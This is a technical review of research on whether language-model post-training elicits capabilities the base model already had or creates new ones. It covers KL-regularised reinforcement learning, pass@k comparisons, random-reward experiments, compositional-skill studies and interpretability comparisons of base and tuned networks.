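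They also compared models at different points in training. With the best programs they found, Olmo 3 7B scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K with random weights and 67.6% after pre-training. Reaching the pre-trained model's best score took a program of about five million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score little, so the length needed had fallen by a factor of about 500. For IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, it fell from 25 million bits to about 10,000.

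This is the best quantitative support so far for the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easier to use. But the comparison has several weaknesses:

- **Contaminated tests.** Post-training for both Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect, and they ran translation and logical-inference tests to check.
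- **Mid-training.** The "pre-trained" models appear to come from the end of the first training stage. SmolLM3 then had 3.2 trillion tokens of mid-training, about 85 times the 37.5 billion unique tokens in its post-training. For Olmo 3 7B, mid-training alone more than doubled the combined mathematics score. The fall in program length therefore can't all be credited to post-training.
- **Higher ceilings.** SmolLM3's best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. If post-training had only shortened the programs, the best score would have stayed the same.

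All the lengths are upper limits, and some are probably very loose. Before post-training, SmolLM3 used a program of about 50 billion bits to reach its best score. That is roughly the size of the model itself (three billion weights at 16 bits each), so the program contained a complete replacement for the model it was supposed to adapt. The fine-tuning data compresses to about 30 million bits, so a program that repeated the fine-tuning from that data should be less than a thousandth as long.

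The complexity of a task *without* a model is even harder to estimate, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not try. They can therefore show that a model lacks only a small amount of information about a task, but they can't calculate how much it already contains.

A more basic problem is that this measure ignores how much computation a program needs. Chess counts as a simple task because a short program could play it perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but no computer could finish running that program. A short program can also be hard to find.

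None of the tasks involved extended tool use. A repair that takes 30 steps may fail because the model chooses the wrong next step after an unexpected error, and a fixed prompt can't anticipate every such error. Results from base models run in the ASAP scaffold suggest that an example of the right layout helps a lot in agent work too, but no one has measured how many bits of information these models would need to match their post-trained versions.

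### What a reward can do near the base model

Counting bits shows how much information it takes to change a model, but not what training will do with the model's existing behaviour. For one common form of reinforcement learning there is an exact answer. It rewards good responses and penalises the model for moving away from where it started. For a given prompt, let $p_0(y)$ be the base model's probability of response $y$, $q(y)$ the probability after training, and $R(y)$ the reward. Training maximises

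$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each $q(y)$ to zero:

$$R(y) - \beta\left[\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)} + 1\right] - \lambda = 0$$

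Solving for $q(y)$ and collecting everything that does not depend on $y$ into a constant $Z$ gives

$$q^*(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this back shows that it is the maximum and not merely a flat point, because

$$J(q) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

and a KL divergence is never negative. The best the model can do is to multiply each base probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescale.

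Suppose that a base model gives the correct answer 5% of the time, that correct answers earn a reward of 1 and others 0, and that $\beta$ is 0.25. The multiplier for a correct answer is $e^4$, or about 54.6. The new probability is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 54.6}{0.05 \times 54.6 + 0.95} \approx 0.74$$

An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever the reward. The table shows how the result depends on $\beta$.

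| Base probability of a correct answer | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 5.2% | 96% |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 0.005% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A large jump in a benchmark score can therefore come entirely from behaviour the base model already had. The change can also look sudden. For two responses $a$ and $b$,

$$\log\frac{q^*(a)}{q^*(b)} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

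so the rarer response becomes the more common one when its advantage in reward, divided by $\beta$, makes up for its lower starting probability. In the 5% example, correct answers overtake wrong ones once $\beta$ drops below about 0.34.

Preference tuning by DPO is based on the same solution. Rearranging it gives the reward as $\beta\log(q^*/p_0)$ plus a constant, which cancels when one subtracts the reward for a worse response from the reward for a better one. The DPO loss contains this difference, with the reference model in place of the base model.

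Actual training may not reach the ideal endpoint that the formula describes. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts will almost never receive a reward for it, even if the formula gives it a 2.2% success rate after training. The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a real network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on easy problems may raise the chance of solving a hard one that has never earned a reward. With a very weak KL penalty or none, the formula sets little practical limit on how far training can move a model.

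### Elicitation and creation

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) base the distinction on a model's accessible support, the behaviour it can produce within a finite budget. Post-training elicits capabilities when it shifts probability within this support and creates them when it changes what the support contains. They argue that this distinction should replace the usual one between fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery.

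Both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can teach a model new behaviour or make its existing behaviour more reliable. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model or a long search can give a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty may only make a model do consistently what it already did occasionally. So when reinforcement learning beats fine-tuning on ordinary examples, the reason may be that only reinforcement learning had access to rare successes. Li and Liu suggest a fairer comparison, in which the fine-tuned model trains on successful attempts that a checker or search has selected.

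They express both methods in terms of free energy, a quantity from physics that balances a system's energy against its disorder. For reinforcement learning, the energy of a response is its negative reward, which leads to the solution above. For fine-tuning, they work backwards from the distribution of example responses, $p_{\text{demo}}$, and find the energy that would produce it:

$$E(y) = -\beta\log\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

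The energy goes to minus infinity if the examples contain a response to which the base model gives zero probability. Li and Liu take this as the natural boundary between elicitation and creation. But the formula can express *any* change of distribution as long as the base probabilities are above zero, so it does not limit what fine-tuning can teach. The boundary also rarely matters in practice, because language models give some probability to almost every sequence of tokens.

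Li and Liu recognise this and divide the accessible and inaccessible behaviour into four cases:

| Base model's behaviour | What training has to do |
|---|---|
| Produces it reliably | Stabilise it |
| Produces it rarely, but often enough to find by repeated sampling | Select the successes and make them more common |
| Would have to pass through a series of unlikely steps | Change how the model searches, for example by rewarding intermediate steps or adding tools |
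| Gives it no probability | Supply new information or a different model |

The first two rows are elicitation, and the last two lead into creation. In the ASAP tests of software repair, the base model fixed 67 bugs in all eight runs, which belong in the first row, and 214 in only some runs, which belong in the second. The 219 it never fixed could belong in the second or third row.

Even with more attempts, the line between those two rows would be unclear. A language model's probability for a whole sequence is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, so a series of unlikely steps is also a rare complete response. Twenty steps that each have a 50% chance of success will all succeed about once in a million attempts. That would look like a rare success to someone who can make ten million attempts, but out of reach to someone limited to a thousand.

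### Can "accessible" do without a budget?

Li and Liu say that accessibility depends on the base model, the sampling method, how answers are checked and the available computation. They do not offer a single way to measure it. Nearly everything would count as accessible if the only requirement were a probability above zero. That definition would avoid the need to choose a computation budget, but it would leave almost nothing for post-training to create.

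Other definitions require different choices. Task complexity sets no limit on attempts, but it needs a program length and a target score, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to pick either because they see no principled way to do it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a system's capability as the targets it can reach with given amounts of work and input. This at least separates two kinds of improvement. A URIAL prompt is assistance because it reduces the work on one occasion without changing the model, while fine-tuning changes what the model retains.

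*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) measures how much information a model absorbs from its training data, without using attempts. The measure is the total number of bits needed to encode each example just before the model trains on it, minus the bits the final model would need for the same examples. If every answer in a dataset begins with the same unusual heading, the heading might take six bits to encode the first time, two the second and almost none after that, so the model absorbs about eight bits from it however large the dataset is. If the dataset instead contains 1,000 unrelated facts that take ten bits each to learn, the model absorbs about 10,000 bits. The first case looks like elicitation and the second like teaching, but no natural number of bits separates the two.

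A better solution is to report results across many sampling budgets. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives this idea a theoretical basis with a "coverage profile", which describes whether a model gives enough probability to rare but good responses. The paper proves that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for success when one samples many responses and keeps the best. In its graph-reasoning experiments, coverage sometimes got worse during training even as the model's overall fit to the data improved, so a lower pre-training loss does not guarantee that sampling will find more good answers.

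If a model succeeds at a task with a small probability $p$ per attempt, it needs about $3/p$ attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. If post-training raises $p$ from 0.1% to 50%, the number of attempts needed falls from about 3,000 to five. Deciding whether this is a new capability requires a budget for sampling from the base model. One reasonable budget is the cost of the post-training itself. If sampling would have produced the behaviour for less, calling it a new capability is hard to justify.

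For agents, whether post-training elicits a capability or creates one also depends on whether we consider a single step or the whole task. Suppose a base model gets each step of a task right half the time, and post-training raises this to 95%. For any single step, this is plainly elicitation. But on a task with 40 consecutive steps and no chance to correct mistakes, the probability of success rises from about one in a trillion to 13%. The base model would not have succeeded in any practical number of attempts, so by the usual definition post-training has created a capability, even though the base model could already do each step.

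## What reinforcement learning does to existing skills

A base model may be able to do every step of a task and still almost never finish it. Reinforcement learning could change this by making the rare complete solutions more common, teaching the model to combine its skills in new ways, or teaching it a skill it lacked. These hypotheses predict different results for pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts.

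| What reinforcement learning does | One attempt | Hundreds of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Makes known solutions more likely | Trained model ahead | Base model catches up or overtakes |
| Combines known skills | Trained model ahead on tasks that need several skills | Trained model stays ahead on those tasks, but not on single-skill tasks |
| Produces new skills | Trained model ahead | Trained model stays ahead even on tasks that need only the new skill |

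The base model can overtake the trained model when both get many attempts, because training may remove rare solutions while it strengthens common ones. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1 has risen from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

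Researchers can't use pass@k to tell a new combination of existing skills from a new skill unless they also test each component skill separately. Such tests are hard to do for ordinary mathematics, so much of the evidence comes from invented functions, data structures and chess.

### Base models catch up with more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. The paper compares Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test,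 the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning had a different effect. After Qwen2.5-Math-7B was fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's written-out solutions, its pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's. Those solutions apparently contained something missing from the base model's own attempts.

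Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random has about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in less than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing doesn't explain the GSM8K result, but the AIME sample is too small to settle much. Programming is a cleaner test because a guess rarely passes a set of unit tests. The versions without reinforcement learning caught up there too, but they had already had some post-training, so they were not base models.

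Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspect that the choice of tasks also explains part of the finding. If a base model can already solve most of a benchmark within a few hundred attempts, training on similar problems does little to make it develop new skills. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems can then hide a real gain on the hard ones.

The evidence on training length is mixed. As Yue and colleagues trained one model for longer, its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but its pass@256 steadily fell. *ProRL* (2025), from NVIDIA, reports that after a much longer run, the trained model solved some problems that its starting model failed however many attempts it had. That run also used more varied tasks, a KL penalty and periodic resets of the penalty's reference model, so length may not be the only reason. The penalty alone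 is probably not the cause, because when Yue and colleagues added a weak one, pass@1 hardly changed and pass@128 was much lower. They leave open whether much larger training runs would eventually overtake the base models.

### Gains from random rewards

A higher score after reinforcement learning need not come from the rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. In an earlier version of the paper, they also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers and 13.8 points from rewarding answers only for their format.

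They attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Let $r$ be the token's new probability divided by its old one, and $A$ the advantage of the response that contains it. The training objective for the token is

$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where clip keeps $r$ between the two limits. When the advantage is positive, the objective stops pushing the token up once $r$ passes $1+\epsilon$. When it is negative, the objective stops pushing the token down once $r$ falls below $1-\epsilon$. Random rewards push up as often as they push down, so without clipping the pushes would roughly cancel out.

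Suppose that $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a token starts with a probability of 0.9. The upper clipping limit is then 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never cancels updates that raise the token's probability. It cancels updates that lower it further once it falls below 0.72. On balance, tokens that were already likely become more likely.

One likely habit of this model was writing code as part of its reasoning. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that under spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to over 90%, and accuracy rose with it. The training increased the use of a method the model already used in most of its answers.

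The effect depends heavily on the model. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. The review lists two alternatives to the clipping explanation. One is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The other is that strong models of any family gain from random rewards, and that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the disagreement is unresolved.

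A low starting score can also exaggerate the gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's official chat format sharply lowered the base model's accuracy, so some of the later improvement may only recover that loss. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to test what a model can already do. Two versions of a model changed by different amounts even when trained on identical responses with identical random rewards. Another trial used strings of random tokens as problems, and the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper's explanation is that the prompt brings out useful behaviour and some of the random updates happen to reinforce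 it.

These findings also weaken the evidence from Yue and colleagues, who worked mostly with Qwen2.5 models. If a base model had memorised some of the test problems, its high pass@k would partly measure memory. This objection applies less to their results on Llama and on programming problems from late 2024.

### Learning to combine functions

Yuan and colleagues avoided memorised problems by inventing the skills. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Suppose that func_16 repeats a string and func_2 reverses it. Then func_2(func_16("ab")) is "baba". The experiment had two stages:

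1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned each function separately. It saw the definitions only while it produced training solutions, and the researchers removed them before fine-tuning, so the model had to remember what each name meant.
2. The model then practised on a subset of the functions without definitions. The researchers tested it on combinations of the other functions, which it had never combined in training.

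For the second stage, they compared reinforcement learning on single functions, reinforcement learning on pairs, and rejection fine-tuning on pairs. In rejection fine-tuning, the model also attempts the problems, but it learns only by imitating its correct attempts.

| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
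| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | 2.6% at most | Not stated |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27–30% | About 15% |

Training on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90% but did not teach it to combine them. Training on pairs of functions carried over to longer chains and to another task. A model that knew the basic skills of the number game Countdown and had been trained to combine string functions scored 35% on Countdown problems with three numbers. In the pass@k results, the starting model caught up with the trained model when given more attempts at problems it already did well on, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead on problems the starting model almost never solved.

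This fits the view that reinforcement learning combines known skills, but the ability to combine them may not have been new. Llama's pre-training data almost certainly included a lot of code with nested function calls. The first stage, which contained only single functions, may also have taught it to treat every problem as a single call. Ignoring the nesting was a common mistake before reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement in the second stage could therefore have come from restoring an ability Llama already had.

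In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) also controlled the pre-training. They trained a transformer from scratch on chains of simple symbol replacements, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve new problems that the pre-trained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. With rejection fine-tuning, performance improved early and then levelled off.

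*Select and Improve* (2026) found a different result with chains of arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning didn't help unless the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. With those examples, it extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. The results may differ because the models in this study practised on chains of three to five parts, while Yuan and colleagues' model practised on pairs, where chance successes are more common. A model learns nothing if it has no successes to reward, as in Qu's experiment on digit operations.

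How pass@k changes also depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) applied identical reinforcement learning to two fine-tuned models. The first had learned the separate skills, and after training it outperformed its starting version at up to 512 attempts. The second had already learned complete solutions to the combined task, and its starting version matched it after 32 attempts. The training therefore appeared to combine skills in a new way in the first model and to amplify an existing ability in the second.

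### Practice on whole tasks and on parts

If a model can learn to combine skills, its training data must include problems that require it to. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of mathematical skills, one skill at a time. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed when a problem required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer from parts to whole tasks and from whole tasks to parts.

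Their tasks involve data structures, which are ways for a program to organise information. In a single-step task, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 in the list [1, 2, 3]. In a composed task, it might have to make an insertion, a deletion and another insertion, and receive a reward only if the final list is correct. One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained only on single-step tasks and another only on composed tasks, for the same number of training steps. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30. Each result is an average over three runs.

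The three kinds of composed task differ in what they require:

- **Repeating one operation.** Both copies improved on the original model, but single-step practice gave only marginal gains on composed tasks.
- **Switching between insertion and deletion.** Single-step practice gave little or no gain on composed tasks. Composed practice clearly helped, and that copy was also about as good at single steps as the copy that had practised nothing else. The same pattern appeared with Olmo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.
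- **Merging several branches of work.** The task was to build a segment tree, which combines results computed earlier and separately. Every version did single steps almost perfectly. Even so, the copy trained on single steps soon fell to near zero on longer composed problems. The copy trained on composed tasks did much better, though it also got much worse as problems grew.

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on the probability of failing a composed task of $T$ steps:

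$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T\,\varepsilon$$

$\varepsilon$ is the error rate on single-step training problems. $C_T$ measures how poorly those problems cover the situations that arise during the whole task, and it is at least $T$ if the model can reach every step without a mistake. With a 2% error rate and 20 steps, even perfect coverage guarantees only that the model fails at most 40% of the time. Situations that are rare in single-step practice, such as a deletion straight after an insertion, weaken the guarantee further. Conversely, a model that rarely fails whole tasks must rarely get the first step wrong, because an error there makes the whole task fail.

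The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because each composed problem gives the model several operations to practise. This could explain why composed practice also helped with single steps, but it can't explain the result on segment trees, where both copies could already do the steps.

*Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar benefit with harder mathematics. It joined problems so that the answer to one became part of the next, trained models on chains of two and tested them on chains of three. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.7% after this training and 46.4% after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%.

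How hard a combination of skills is to learn depends on its structure as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked the expressions that models wrote for Countdown. The models learned evenly divided expressions such as (8 − 2) × (3 + 4) before deeply nested ones. They still struggled when most of the operations were on the right-hand side, as in 20 − (3 × (5 − 1)).

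### Rare moves in chess

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to follow models through every stage of training. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, written as sequences of moves with no ordinary language. For supervised fine-tuning, they used pre-trained models to generate possible continuations of a puzzle, then arranged these as written-out reasoning followed by the correct solution. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for solving puzzles, but only if every move was correct. The pre-training games, post-training puzzles and test puzzles shared no board positions.

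The researchers estimated the probability of each legal move before and after reinforcement learning, averaging over 128 samples of reasoning per position. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three. It also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favoured, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. Making the model uniformly more confident in its earlier preferences would not produce this mixture of changes, and a formula for such a change fitted the data only moderately well.

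However, "below 5%" is not very rare. A model that plays a move 4% of the time has a nearly 50% chance of playing it at least once in 16 attempts. Making such a move more likely is elicitation, although a solution that needs three such moves would appear only about once in 15,600 attempts.

In Shen and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 throughout, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat for every model tested at this stage except the smallest. They think this is because the models found new correct moves on some puzzles while their mistakes on others were reinforced, and the two effects offset each other. Pass@k can therefore stay flat even when a model has learned new correct moves. More pre-training often raised pass@16 more than reinforcement learning with the same amount of compute.

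Pre-training also largely determined how much reinforcement learning could achieve. Across model sizes and amounts of data, models with lower pre-training loss had higher pass@1 after reinforcement learning, with an absolute rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern across 14 checkpoints, from 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. Its pre-training mixture was 30% mid-training-style data throughout, so the experiment can't show what a separate mid-training stage would add.

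After reinforcement learning, the models considered more and better candidate moves in their reasoning, but they did not look further ahead and still struggled to find continuations of more than five moves.

### From short tasks to long ones

Together, these experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve coordination without first adding new component skills. It works when the model already has the component skills, the training tasks require them together, and the model succeeds often enough to earn some rewards. Recent base models meet the last condition for many software repairs, since they already complete some of them when run with ASAP. Results from He and colleagues suggest that practicing whole repairs improves coordination more than separate exercises in finding, editing and testing code.

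But the synthetic tasks make coordination easier than it is in real work. In the string and data-structure problems, the model can read the next operation in the question, whereas an agent repairing software has to decide whether to read another file, make an edit or run a test. Countdown and chess require the model to choose, but neither tests whether it can recover from a mistake in the outside world. In the chess experiment, one wrong move ended the puzzle. Recovery after a failed test was one of the largest differences between base and post-trained models in software repair.

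He and colleagues also ran a small trial on tool use. Training on requests that needed several tool calls again worked better than training on single calls. The benchmark categories they used cover parallel calls, so the model did not have to read one result before choosing the next action.

Long tasks also make the reward less informative. The usual method gives every token in a successful attempt the same credit, whether or not it contributed. A two-function problem leaves little room for wasted steps, but a 30-step repair can succeed despite ten pointless commands, which the update then reinforces.

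The pass@k test also takes a lot of compute at this length. Giving a model 256 attempts at each of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, with up to 30 steps per attempt, could take 3.84 million steps. Qin and colleagues gave their base models eight attempts. In mathematics, base models needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with post-trained ones, so if a post-trained agent led at eight attempts, we couldn't tell whether training had made known repairs more likely or taught the agent new combinations.

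## What post-training changes inside the network

When pass@k results can't show what training did, researchers can compare the base and post-trained networks directly. The two have the same architecture, and post-training starts from the base model's weights, so each component in one has a counterpart in the other.

These comparisons mostly use the network's internal states. Each token's state is a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Components called attention heads copy information from the states of earlier tokens to those of later ones. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final state of the last token.

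### Three ways to compare checkpoints

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds an internal state $h$ from a few directions in a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j\,d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, which ideally corresponds to one concept. The strength $f_j$ is zero for nearly all features on any one token, and $b$ is a constant. To compare checkpoints, researchers train a dictionary on the base model and test how well it rebuilds the post-trained model's states.

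Activation patching runs the base and post-trained models on the same prompt and copies internal states from one into the other. If copying states into the base model makes it give the post-trained model's answer, those states account for the difference between the two models' answers.

Steering adds a direction $v$ to a state $h$, giving $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers then check whether the model's behaviour changes.

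| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary transfer | The two models' states contain much the same features | Whether either model uses those features, and whether rare ones changed |
| Activation patching | The copied states carry the difference at that layer | Which earlier computation produced the difference; the hybrid may also behave unlike either model |
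| Steering | The direction can cause the behaviour | Whether the model normally relies on that direction |

Conclusions from steering experiments also depend on which model researchers steer. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports directions that increase or reduce backtracking in models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. This shows how the fine-tuned models control backtracking, but not whether their base models could already backtrack.

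### Features before and after chat tuning

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that a sparse autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B reconstructed the chat version's middle-layer states nearly as well as one trained on the chat version. The base autoencoder did need more features per token. The chat model's loss on general text was 1.70 with its original states, 1.78 with states reconstructed by the chat autoencoder, and 1.80 with states reconstructed by the base autoencoder. Deleting the states raised the loss to 10.37.

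The transfer also worked for a small Qwen model but failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed an unusual amount during tuning. In every model, it failed for a few tokens with very large internal states, such as the marker at the start of a text. The main comparison left out these tokens, which made up less than 1% of the total.

Looking for new features requires a different tool. A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models, with a base direction and a chat direction for each feature. If the base direction shrinks to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the usual training method produces many false cases. To keep the number of active features low, it adds a penalty for each feature:

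$$f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

A crosscoder can make a concept that both models share look new. If a feature is weaker in the base model, setting its base direction to zero can lower the penalty more than it raises the error. The crosscoder can also rebuild the concept in the base model from several other features.

Minder and colleagues tested 3,176 features in Gemma 2 2B that appeared to exist only in the chat model, and found that most were also in the base model. A different method for finding features, which keeps only the strongest ones in each batch of text, largely avoided this error and found more features that were specific to the chat model. These included features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. Chat tuning therefore added features to this model, but the ones the researchers describe concern how an assistant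 should respond, not skills such as arithmetic.

### An existing circuit with more parts

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how LLaMA-7B keeps track of objects. After reading which object was in each of seven boxes, the model had to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". They found a circuit, meaning a set of components that together perform a task, made up of 72 attention heads. It relies mainly on the correct object's position in the text. Some heads find this position, others pass it on, and a last group uses it to fetch the object.

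They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of all other heads with an average.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

The original circuit preserved at least 88% of each tuned model's accuracy, and its parts kept their roles. That figure overstates the reuse because the base model already scored 66%. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points, but the original heads account for only six or seven of those points.

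The rest required other heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit from scratch in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. The additional heads did the same jobs as the original ones, so fine-tuning kept the method but used more heads to carry it out. These heads were already in LLaMA-7B, which has the same architecture, but were not part of its circuit.

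Patching supports this account. When the researchers copied the output of the object-fetching heads from a model tuned on arithmetic into LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose to the tuned model's level. But they took these heads from the larger circuit, so the test doesn't separate the effect of improving the old heads from the effect of adding new ones to the circuit.

### Why the tools may favour reuse

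Prakash and colleagues could compare circuits because the base model already did the task fairly well. If it had lacked the skill, there would have been no original circuit to look for. Studies that start from a working circuit therefore select cases where reuse is likely.

A dictionary trained on a base model has a similar bias, since it can represent a new state only with old features. Anything those features miss is left unexplained, and this may barely change the average loss. If a new feature matters on one token in 10,000, and losing it adds 2 to the loss on that token, the average rises by only 0.0002. In the Mistral test, the base dictionary explained 61% of the variation in the chat model's states, compared with 69% for the chat model's own dictionary, even though the losses were almost equal. Kissane and colleagues also ask why chat models refuse requests that base models don't,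 if their states are so similar.

The standard crosscoder has the opposite bias, because it labels shared features as new. Counting features is therefore a poor way to tell whether post-training reuses existing features or creates new ones. A better test is to give the base model only what post-training supposedly added and see whether it then performs like the post-trained model.

### Steering a base model through a problem

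Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, ran such a test on nine pairs of models, each a base model and a "thinking" version that reasons at length before answering. They first used a very small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal.

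For each category, they then trained a steering direction in the base model. They ran the thinking model's solutions through the base model, found the tokens on which the two disagreed, and adjusted the directions to make the thinking model's choice more likely. A small additional network learned how strongly to steer. The resulting hybrid writes a solution as follows:

1. Both models predict the next token from the solution so far. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
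2. If they disagree, the thinking model's internal state indicates which category of reasoning step is due.
3. The hybrid adds that category's direction to the base model's state, and the base model chooses the token.

The test separates the ability to take a reasoning step from the choice of when to take it. The base model supplies the first and the thinking model the second. If post-training mainly organises existing skills, good timing should make the base model almost as accurate as the thinking model. If post-training adds skills, timing should help much less, because the base model can't take a step it doesn't know. The measure is

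$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{thinking} - \text{base}}$$

The fairest comparison uses three thinking models that share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and have similar final scores. Accuracies for the base model, the hybrid and the thinking model are percentages.

| Thinking model | Post-training | GSM8K | Gap recovered | MATH-500 | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
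| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5 / 95.5 / 97.2 | 94% | 61.1 / 81.8 / 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's reasoning | 69.4 / 78.4 / 97.6 | 32% | 61.0 / 66.4 / 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 69.7 / 77.9 / 97.9 | 29% | 60.9 / 66.3 / 98.3 | 14% |

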